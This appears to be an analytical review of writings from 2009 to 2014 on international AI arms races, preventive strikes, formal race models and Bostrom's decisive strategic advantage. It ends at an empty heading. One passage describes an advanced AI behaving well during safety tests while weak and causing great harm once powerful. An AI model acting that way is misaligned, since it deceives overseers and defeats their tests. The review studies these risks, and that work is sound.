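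In de Garis's scenario, the Terrans attack first because they must act before the artilects, or people who have merged with machines, become too intelligent to defeat. The Cosmists expect the attack and prepare for it, and each side's preparations give the other a reason to hurry. The Terrans' deadline is much like that of a state that is behind in a race to AGI. De Garis saw that the approach of success could itself start the war.

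But the sides in de Garis's war are factions with opposite beliefs about whether anyone should build the machines. The Terrans, who oppose building them, would only want to destroy the Cosmists' research. A state that is losing a race to AGI usually wants the technology for itself, so it could also steal the research, speed up its own programme, or bargain for a share of the results. De Garis's prediction of war depends on ruling out those alternatives, which he did by describing the disagreement as almost religious.

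## 2009 to 2012: arms control and the intelligence explosion

De Garis's factions had little to bargain over, because one side wanted no artilects at all. States that want the same technology might at least try to limit their race by treaty, and *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) considered that possibility. Carl Shulman worked with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Several authors had asked governments to slow AI research to allow time to make intelligent machines safe. Opponents replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rule, and some cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman's paper discussed how software as capable as skilled humans differs from nuclear weapons. Its abstract describes competition as an obstacle to regulation and does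 not mention attacking a competitor.

Bibliographies disagree about who wrote the paper. One credits Shulman alone, but the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), lists Shulman and Stuart Armstrong as joint authors. Tomasik also lists both in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), and adds that the paper was for a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain in July 2009. The Singularity Institute published the paper, so its list is the best of these records, and Armstrong was probably a co-author.

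In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong wrote a separate extended abstract for *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays on the intelligence explosion. They argued that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but that AI would be harder to control. They also announced a game-theoretic model of the race. They did not discuss the possibility that a state behind in the race might strike first, although most of their premises suggest it.

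### How six months could become ten years

Shulman and Armstrong worried that the speed of research could upset the balance of power. A government might launch "an AI Manhattan Project", gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and use it to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals only months behind would then lag by many generations of technology until their own explosions began. Shulman and Armstrong did not expect AI weapons as such to upset the balance, because a state slightly behind in military drones could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

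If the leader's intelligence explosion starts six months before its rival's and makes its research 20 times as fast, the leader makes 0.5 × 20 = 10 years of ordinary progress in those six months. The rival, still working at the old speed, has only reached the point where the leader's explosion began.

If the rival's research then speeds up by the same factor, the gap stays at ten years of ordinary progress, which is again six months of work at the new speed. So the leader's advantage is very large, but it isn't permanent unless the leader's research keeps accelerating or the leader holds the rival back. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a recent restatement of the argument, includes the second possibility, that a leader with a sufficient lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development while it builds an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

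Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first five nuclear powers to judge whether a government could get months or years ahead. These countries tested their first bombs three to eight years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union had help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and Britain from having formally taken part in it. If research ran 20 times faster, the four years between the American and Soviet tests would equal 80 years of ordinary progress, roughly the progress made from 1945 to 2025.

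These dates mark when each country finished, though, and France and China began their weapons programmes later than the others. We can therefore learn little from their tests about how far apart two states would be if both were racing. The Soviet Union was racing, and it stole much of the leader's work. Software might be even easier to steal, and the thief may already own the computers needed to run a copied AI system. The Soviet government still had to build plants to make the bomb material after its spies copied a design. Shulman and Armstrong recognised the general problem and said that the full paper would weigh a project's internal growth against the spread of its technology to others.

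The speedup also applies only to research. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, with four for research and design and six for building, testing and training. If AI makes only the first part 20 times faster, the weapon takes 0.2 + 6 = 6.2 years. A rival six months behind would have the same weapon about six months after the leader. Ten years of research progress would give the leader ten years of military advantage only if AI also sped up factories and field tests by about as much.

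### Whether the leader could disarm a nuclear power

Shulman and Armstrong wrote that a leader many generations ahead was much more likely to be able to disarm its nuclear rivals safely than a leader one generation ahead. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether even a lead of many generations would be enough. If it would not, a laggard with nuclear weapons has much less to fear.

The political scientist James Fearon argued that AGI probably would not cancel nuclear deterrence, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To do so, he wrote, it would have to provide either a first strike that reliably disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence against whatever weapons survive. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the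 same time. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so Fearon could not see how even a superintelligent system would reliably estimate the chance of success.

As a rough calculation, suppose a country has 100 separate launchers and stores, and an attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. For a 90 percent chance overall, the attacker needs about 99.9 percent against each. The attacker's odds could be better if the chances are not independent, since one shared weakness might disable everything at once. But then the attacker would be risking its cities on a single method that it had never tried in full.

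The target can make the problem harder by using decoys, choosing its movements at random, cutting its command systems off from outside networks and finding ways to deliver a bomb that do not depend on missiles. Fearon noted that American missile defence seems to have encouraged Russia to develop some of these already. His main example of what nuclear forces can do is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy by comparison, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. On this view, AGI could multiply a country's wealth many times over without making it safe for that country to conquer a state like North Korea.

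Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is less confident that deterrence will last. AI-assisted research might let an attacker locate submarines and mobile launchers, guide missiles more precisely and intercept the missiles that survive. These improvements would reinforce each other, because a first strike that misses two missiles may still succeed if the defence can stop two. Small arsenals would also be more exposed than large ones. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each target would destroy them all about 90 percent of the time if there were ten instead of 100.

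Fearon accepted that AGI might improve the odds of a first strike against forces that stay as they are, but expected the target to respond. Responding takes time, which the laggard lacks in Shulman and Armstrong's scenario, and it might have to choose its countermeasures before it knows what they must counter. But Fearon also expects delays between almost any idea for a weapon and its use, so the leader would need time too. The major nuclear powers already have forces designed to survive a surprise attack, so a laggard among them would have done the harder part of the work. A sudden, safe disarming of a major nuclear power therefore looks unlikely, though less so if AGI greatly shortens production time.

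If Fearon is right, a laggard with secure nuclear forces also has little reason to attack the leader's project, because those forces already deter conquest. But the laggard would need to believe that its weapons protect it. In the same volume, Karl Mueller warned that the mere fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first, even if such a strike is technically unrealistic.

Fearon also argued for assuming some limits on what AGI could do before drawing conclusions about policy. If AGI could do anything that physics allows, Fearon reasoned, no defence would help, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Even racing would make little sense, since nobody could trust their own government with that much power.

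### Accidents and cheats

The other danger in the 2011 abstract is an accident, and nuclear deterrence offers no protection against it. Fearon did not address this danger, writing that he had no considered views on artificial systems that might themselves threaten security. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an advanced AI might behave well during safety tests, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it became powerful. They wrote that developers could very probably avoid this with enough time and care, but a race might not allow them the time.

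They compared this with the fear, during the Manhattan Project, that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Scientists made informal calculations and judged this extremely improbable. A more formal analysis confirmed their judgment only after the tests, too late to have helped. Because the estimated risk was so small, the episode is little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of extinction.

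The state that wins an AI race gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of an accident, so each competitor has a reason to accept more danger than is good for the world. More computing power, for example, would let AI systems work faster or in greater numbers, but people could no longer supervise them in detail. Shulman and Armstrong expected the governments most optimistic or careless about risk to be the most likely to take the lead.

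Both dangers strengthen the case for an agreement. A new nuclear power is a limited threat to other states, because deterrence is fairly stable and the existing nuclear powers protect their allies. An intelligence explosion in one country could put every other country at risk of domination or accident. Shulman and Armstrong did not think an outright ban was politically realistic without strong evidence of near-term danger, because ordinary AI advances bring such large benefits. They saw more promise in an agreement that allowed slower, more careful development and shared the gains.

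Verification was the first obstacle. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, specialised equipment that inspectors can recognise. Shulman and Armstrong thought in 2011 that AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout a country. One participant in an online discussion of an earlier version of Tomasik's essay, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, credited the 2009 paper with suggesting lie detection to check compliance, but doubted that governments would tolerate it. The problem looks easier for AI that depends on very large numbers of specialised chips, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) treats as relatively tractable to monitor.

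The second obstacle was that punishment might not work. When a country breaks a nuclear agreement, other states can impose sanctions that may still hurt it. But a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to withstand them. If its research ran 20 times faster than normal and other governments needed three months to discover the violation, it would already have made five years of ordinary progress. It would make another forty years of progress during two years of sanctions.

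American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the air in the days and weeks after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. According to the same piece, an AI breakthrough would probably not leave an equivalent trace. The United States also had less need to learn of the Soviet bomb before the test, because its arsenal was still larger than that of a country that had just tested one bomb.

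If punishment after success is useless, other states have to stop the cheat before it succeeds. This conclusion follows closely from Shulman and Armstrong's argument, though they did not draw it. If the suspected state ignores demands and economic pressure, others can act on an early warning only through sabotage or an attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Baruch's penalties had raised the same prospect in 1946, but violations of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have been easy to identify, whereas forbidden AI research could look almost the same as ordinary research.

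Weak evidence makes early enforcement dangerous. Suppose one of 200 suspicious computing sites hides a forbidden project, and inspectors detect such a project 90 percent of the time but wrongly accuse an innocent site 5 percent of the time. On average they will accuse about ten innocent sites, so an accused site has only about an 8 percent chance of being guilty. More inspections could correct most of the mistakes, but a government that fears an intelligence explosion within weeks might not wait for them.

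Shulman and Armstrong hoped that early AI might solve the problem of enforcement. If the first systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules and "go slow" on later steps. The leader would be in a much stronger version of the American position in 1946, but everyone else would have to trust it. The 2011 abstract mentions permanent totalitarianism as a possible result of a national monopoly, so a state that expected to be subject to a rival's monopoly would have a reason to prevent it. Shulman and Armstrong expected such distrust to make states push their own AI research harder.

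### Doubts about a ban

In a footnote to a 2010 paper, which Tomasik quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers described a related discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the American military or another part of the government would try to prevent the creation of human-level or more advanced AI because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created such AI first. Chalmers added that, by this reasoning, the American government would see Chinese AI as far more dangerous than its own.

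This was an informal conversation, so it is weak evidence of what the government would have done. The reasoning, like Vinge's argument against bans, assumes that the United States could stop AI research at home but not abroad. Without that assumption, fear of Chinese AI would be a reason to attack, but Chalmers's footnote mentions only a possible arms race.

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), a law journal article, the law professor John McGinnis argued against a ban. He wanted the American government to support "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not endanger humans. He thought that giving up or inhibiting AI would "empower the worst nations on earth", because AI had become so central to military power. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, McGinnis wrote that a global agreement on AI-driven weapons would face the same "insuperable obstacles" as nuclear disarmament. Such weapons bring strength and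 prestige, he argued, and international institutions could not verify that states had stopped preparing and producing them.

McGinnis's argument is stronger against complete relinquishment than against every form of regulation, because nuclear disarmament is an unusually demanding comparison. States never abolished nuclear weapons, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements over more than fifty years.

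The political scientist Ted Greenwood, whom Tomasik quotes, concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue at the time. He later gave more credit to the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, but even that treaty restricted only one application of known technology. A treaty on AI weapons might work the same way, by limiting weapons that inspectors can count. To prevent an intelligence explosion, states would have to restrict the research itself, and the record Greenwood describes is much less encouraging for that kind of restriction.

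People still make the general objection to AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the view that the United States and China are investing heavily in AI because it could amplify a state's power. McGinnis's answer to that kind of rivalry was to support research at home. A government that trusted neither treaties nor its ability to win the race would be left with force, which McGinnis did not propose.

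### Miller's imaginary president

The economist James Miller wrote about that choice directly in *Singularity rising* (2012). He expected an obedient "ultra-AI" to give a country "control of everything", including the ability to end its rivals' AI projects at once. Rivals might therefore race even if they knew haste could destroy the world. Miller illustrated the problem with imaginary speeches by an American president to his generals, and later posted several of them in the discussion of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*.

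In one speech, the American and Chinese teams are so small that neither country's spies can penetrate the other's team. The Chinese programme has only twenty software engineers. The president considers mutual monitoring but expects both sides to show inspectors a fake project while the real one continues in secret. He orders his own team to move quickly.

In another, the Chinese project is larger and American spies have located it. The president orders an immediate bombing because the Chinese are "on track to finish a few months before we do". This is a preventive attack by the side that is behind, a case Shulman and Armstrong had left out. To discourage retaliation, the president plans to tell China that the American team is hidden at sea and that China will be treated extremely well after the Americans succeed if it does not strike back. This plan also has a commitment problem, because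 China would have to believe a promise that nobody could enforce once the United States had its AI.

The two speeches differ in whether the project can be found. Inspectors and bombers both need to know where it is, so a project that is easy to locate makes a treaty easier to verify and a limited attack possible.

In Miller's most extreme speech, the president believes China is close to building an AI but cannot find the project. American developers estimate that the Chinese AI has a 20 percent chance of exterminating humanity. The president orders a nuclear attack on all of China. He expects it to kill more than a billion people and China to retaliate with nuclear and biological weapons. Fallout and disease would eventually kill everyone else, but he is 90 percent confident that the United States can build an AI within 15 years that could reverse the damage. With China out of the race, his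 team could spend a decade making that AI safe.

The president calls the war his moral duty, but by his own numbers the margin in its favor is fairly narrow. If the Chinese finish, humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival. If the United States attacks, and we assume that humanity dies out unless the American AI arrives in time, the chance of survival is 0.9 × (1 − x), where x is the chance that the American AI is itself fatal. This is above 80 percent only if x is less than about 11 percent. Even a perfectly safe American AI would improve humanity's chances by just ten percentage points, and if the real risk from the Chinese AI is 10 percent instead of 20, the war would not improve them at all.

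The 20 percent estimate comes from American developers, who are judging a competitor using information from the CIA. The president also admits that he would deceive China about the danger if it helped his side win, even if the Chinese AI were just as safe. China's leader has reason to suspect this, and he denies having a programme when the president calls to urge him to slow down.

Russell had hoped that a threat of war would make war unnecessary, but Miller's president decides he cannot threaten China, because China would then move its developers out of reach.

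## 2013: the first formal model of the race to AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013) presents the first formal model of a race to AI and examines how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. The teams can only race, whereas Miller's imaginary president could also negotiate or bomb. Shulman and Armstrong had announced such a model in 2011. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published the paper as a report in 2013, and *AI and Society* printed a version in 2016.

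### The elements of the model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, which represents how fast it could work if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is random and independent of the others', with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

Safety slows a team down. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. This step involves no chance, so a team that is even slightly ahead always wins.

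The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because only the first AI counts.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's success is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. All teams have the same enmity towards each other. Armstrong and colleagues noted that enmity could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they left that case out.

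If the winner's safety is s, the winner's expected payoff is therefore s, and each loser's is (1 − e)s. When the teams are states, enmity (e) is the parameter that can represent fear of domination. A government that expects a victorious rival to rule it forever has an enmity close to 1.

The higher the maximum capability, µ, the more the race depends on skill and resources rather than on taking risks. Giving up all precautions always adds exactly one point to a team's score. If µ is 10, capabilities range from 0 to 10, and one point rarely changes the order of the teams. If µ is 0.5, any team can overtake any other by being reckless enough.

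Armstrong and colleagues found the Nash equilibrium for three cases, which differ in what the teams know about capabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

### Two teams that know each other's strength

When every team knows every other team's capability, the result depends on the gap in capability between the top two teams. Let Δ be that gap, s the leader's safety and t the second team's safety.

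The laggard has to make up the gap by being less safe, so it can overtake the leader only if t is below s − Δ. Its best way of winning is to go just under that level, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It prefers to stay behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the race, because more safety makes its success more likely. The highest safety level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake is s = Δ/e. If the gap (Δ) is at least as large as the enmity (e), the leader can choose complete safety.

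The 2013 report gives only the leader's safety level. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also gives the laggard's, which is (1 − e)Δ/e. At these levels the teams have equal scores. If a tie counts as a win for the leader, the leader wins, but it would lose if it added any more safety.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.2, the laggard's is 1.0 and enmity is 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Both teams score 0.8. The leader wins and has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. The laggard's expected payoff from losing is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Overtaking the leader would give it slightly less than 0.2, so it has no reason to try.

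Both teams would be better off if both chose complete safety. The leader would still win, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the laggard could then cut its safety to 0.79, win by a hundredth of a point and raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.79. The leader could retake first place by cutting its safety to 0.98. The laggard could then go down to 0.77, the leader to 0.96, and so on until the leader reached 0.4. The same team would still be in front, but a disaster would be much more likely.

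The risk of disaster depends heavily on enmity. With the same gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. If enmity is only 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

The game has other equilibria besides Δ/e, which the 2013 report presents as the answer. If the laggard in the example chose no safety at all, the leader would have to choose 0.2 to stay ahead, and neither team could gain by changing its choice alone. Any safety level for the leader between Δ and Δ/e (or complete safety, if Δ/e is above 1) fits some equilibrium, because a team that is going to lose is no worse off for being reckless. There are good reasons to pick the safest equilibrium. If the leader slipped up and let a laggard with no precautions win, the laggard would be certain to cause a disaster, which is worse for it than losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that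 the game has only one equilibrium once some luck enters the race, and that this equilibrium approaches Δ/e as the luck disappears. Still, the report's risk figures for this case are the lowest its rules allow.

### Teams that know less

In the case with no information, teams don't even know their own capabilities, so they all choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when

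s = µ/(en),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which teams do not know their own capability was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. That ignorance would end as researchers learned which approaches work, so the case may not fit the final stage of a race, even if it fitted 2013 well.

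In the case with private information, each team knows its own capability and only the odds for the others. A strong team expects to win anyway, so it has more to lose from cutting safety. A weak team will probably win only if its rivals are weak too, and it accepts more danger to improve its chances. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to complete safety. With two teams this is x/(1 + e).

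The two teams from the example above, with µ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, show how much the risk of disaster can depend on what teams know. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 and the laggard about 0.67. The leader wins, with a 20 percent risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 60 percent.

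The order changes if the laggard is much weaker. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is larger than the enmity, so the leader can be completely safe under public information. Under private information, the leader doesn't know it is so far ahead, and the risk stays at 20 percent.

### How the risk changes

Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities that chance might assign, which gives the overall probability of disaster in each case. With no information it is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. For private information, let k stand for en − e + 1. The risk is then

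- 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, and
- kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

With public information it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. For a larger µ, the formula has an extra term, + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). The table gives some results in percent. The units of capability are arbitrary, so the results illustrate how the model behaves and are not estimates of the danger from real AI.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
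| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 44 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The risk falls as capability becomes more important. With two teams, public information and an enmity of 1, it drops from 67 percent to 23 percent as µ rises from 1 to 4. When µ is close to zero, teams take almost no precautions in any of the three cases. Armstrong and colleagues thought that µ depends mostly on the technology and that people could do little to change it, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

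Lower enmity also reduces the risk, and they saw more ways to achieve it: building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more specific method for companies, a "windfall clause", in which developers promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues added this clause to the 2013 model. If all competitors sign it, losing is less bad because some of the winner's profits go to causes the losers also value. In the example with capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, suppose both teams pledge half the prize and consider the donations 20 percent as bad as a disaster. The effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Even after giving away half the prize, the leader is better off, with an expected payoff of about 0.65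 instead of 0.4.

This depends on the winner keeping its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledged that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. The commitment problem would be even worse with a state that had won a race to AGI.

More teams usually mean more danger, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 42 to 67 percent. Under private information, adding teams can lower the risk when µ is high. At a µ of 4, it falls from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

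Armstrong and colleagues concluded that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one reader went further, inferring that people should hope for a monopoly rich enough to absorb most AI researchers. A monopoly would end the race in the model. Between states, it could mean either a joint project or control of the technology by one country, which might make that country's rivals consider war.

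### Why more information can be more dangerous

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having no information about capabilities is never more dangerous than having private or public information, but public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity are low. With two teams, a µ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 percent if capabilities are public and 56 percent if they are private. This result depends on choosing the safest equilibrium, since the most dangerous one allowed by their rules would put the public risk at 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues describe the exception for public information in the body of the report, but they state in their abstract that the danger increases the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

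When µ is high, private information is much safer than public information. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 10, the overall risk of disaster is about 1.3 percent under private information and 9.7 percent under public information. Under private information, a team cuts its safety only if its capability is below 2, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are that weak, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Under public information, the leader cuts its safety whenever the laggard is within one point of it, however strong both are, which happens 19 percent of the time.

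Two strong teams that know they are nearly tied can each see that a small cut in safety would decide the race. Without that knowledge, each would probably assume it was well ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams might keep their knowledge to themselves where capability or enmity is high, though they admitted that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements.

This advice depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replaced it with a rule under which a higher score only makes winning more likely. They called the strength of this effect the race's decisiveness, m. With a lead of 0.2 points, a team wins about 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and about 77 percent if m is 6. The 2013 rule is the limit as m goes to infinity.

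When luck matters, a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory, so teams that know they are close have much less reason to make one and quickly become more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main numerical example, with two teams, a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer until m reaches about 6. Above that point it isn't much worse, because the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases. A government that took the 2013 abstract as general advice to hide its progress could make the race more dangerous. In the newer model, as in the 2013 one, having no information is at least as safe as having private information.

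They also looked for these effects in history. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force, hoping that the United States would think it was far behind and give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, but the Americans responded by rapidly building more missiles. By 1961 they had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The episode is good evidence that a state may speed up when it wrongly thinks it is losing, but weaker evidence about safety, since the number of missiles a country builds doesn't show how many precautions it skipped.

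A reader in the *AI arms race* discussion also pointed out that each team in the model sets its safety level once and keeps it until someone builds the AI. A real laboratory might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their current work could kill everyone, so learning about its own progress could reduce the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise classes the 2013 model as a static race, which leaves out the problems of observing rivals and coordinating with them over time.

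Mutual restraint can look more achievable when competitors choose repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that set their speed at every moment, anywhere from a complete pause to full speed. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and holding back are both equilibria. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned that teams might agree to leave a dangerous equilibrium, but their model does not let teams make such an agreement. The abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), adds that the results would be a guide to safer development only if they persisted in more realistic models.

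### What a team can do

A team makes one decision in the entire model, which is how safe to be. The information case determines what it can base the decision on:

- With no information, it chooses a single safety level.
- With private information, it chooses a safety level for each capability it might turn out to have.
- With public information, it chooses a safety level after learning every team's capability.

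A team in the model cannot raise its own capability, switch to a safer technology, drop out or revise its choice after seeing what a rival does. It also cannot bluff as the Soviet leaders did, since the information case fixes what everyone knows. The mergers, trust-building and secrecy that Armstrong and colleagues recommended would change n, e or the information case, which no team can do during the game. In other models of competition, players have more options. Bova and colleagues list advertising, lobbying, collaborating, disclosing information, and monitoring, rewarding or punishing other players.

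A team in the 2013 model can affect a rival only through its own safety level. It cannot steal, slow, damage or destroy the rival's work, or threaten to do so. A team that is behind and has an enmity of 1, meaning it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster for everyone, can only take fewer precautions or accept defeat.

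## 2014: decisive strategic advantage and the Baruch Plan in Superintelligence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives states more choices than the teams have in the 2013 race model. A state can steal or destroy a foreign AI project, or conquer the country that hosts it, and a project falling behind may launch a desperate attack. But Bostrom devotes only one paragraph, in chapter 14, to the desperate attack. Chapter 5, which sets out his theory of power between rivals, is mostly about how far ahead the leader could get and what it would do with its lead.

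### How takeoff speed affects a lead

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages that are enough for a project to achieve "complete world domination". A project can have this advantage without ever using it. Whether any project gets one depends mainly on how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it, and on how far the leader is ahead of the next project.

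Bostrom calls the rise beyond human level the takeoff. It begins when AI matches an ordinary adult and ends at "strong superintelligence", which far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Its speed equals the skilled effort put into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the takeoff to accelerate sharply after the "crossover", when the system starts doing most of the work of improving itself, because each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next.

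If the leader is months ahead and takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. In a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible. In Bostrom's example, the leader starts six months before its rival, and each project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader becomes superintelligent in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could make permanent by disabling the competing projects.

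If the final stage lasts b months and the lead is L months, the leader finishes in month 9 + b and the rival reaches the crossover in month 9 + L. The first nine months don't affect the order of these events, so the leader finishes before the rival reaches the crossover whenever L is greater than b. A four-month lead is enough if the final stage takes three months, but not if it takes six. In Bostrom's example, a rival that wants to stop the leader by force must do so by month 12, when its own system has been at human level for only six months.

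### Six races between the superpowers

To judge what leads are realistic, Bostrom compared the dates at which countries first achieved six technologies that the superpowers considered important. For the first two countries, he gives these approximate gaps:

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 |
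| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that leads typically last a few months to a few years, longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Five of the six gaps exceed the three-month final stage in his example, but only three exceed six months.

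The gaps depend heavily on what counts as the same achievement, as Bostrom admits. He measured the fusion gap to the Soviet test of 1955, in which most of the explosive power came from fusion. The Soviet test of 1953 also used some fusion, and counting it would cut the gap from 36 months to about nine. For human spaceflight he evidently counted the American flight of May 1961, which did not reach orbit. An American first orbited the Earth ten months after the first Soviet cosmonaut did. All six gaps also come from a single rivalry.

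None of these leads allowed a country to dominate the world, and the country that was behind did not attack the other's project in any of the six races. This is some evidence against expecting an attack on a rival's AGI project, but it is limited because nobody thought that a satellite or a better missile would let a rival rule forever. The atomic bomb came closest to such a threat, and the Soviet Union responded with spies and its own programme.

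AI leads might shrink or grow for reasons that did not apply to missiles. Followers can usually copy a leader's ideas, but Bostrom thought that a follower could fall too far behind to understand the leader's work well enough to use it. The leader could also sabotage its competitors. An AI system has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe, but Bostrom says in an endnote that a thief could carry the system away on a portable memory device.

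### Why American restraint is a poor guide

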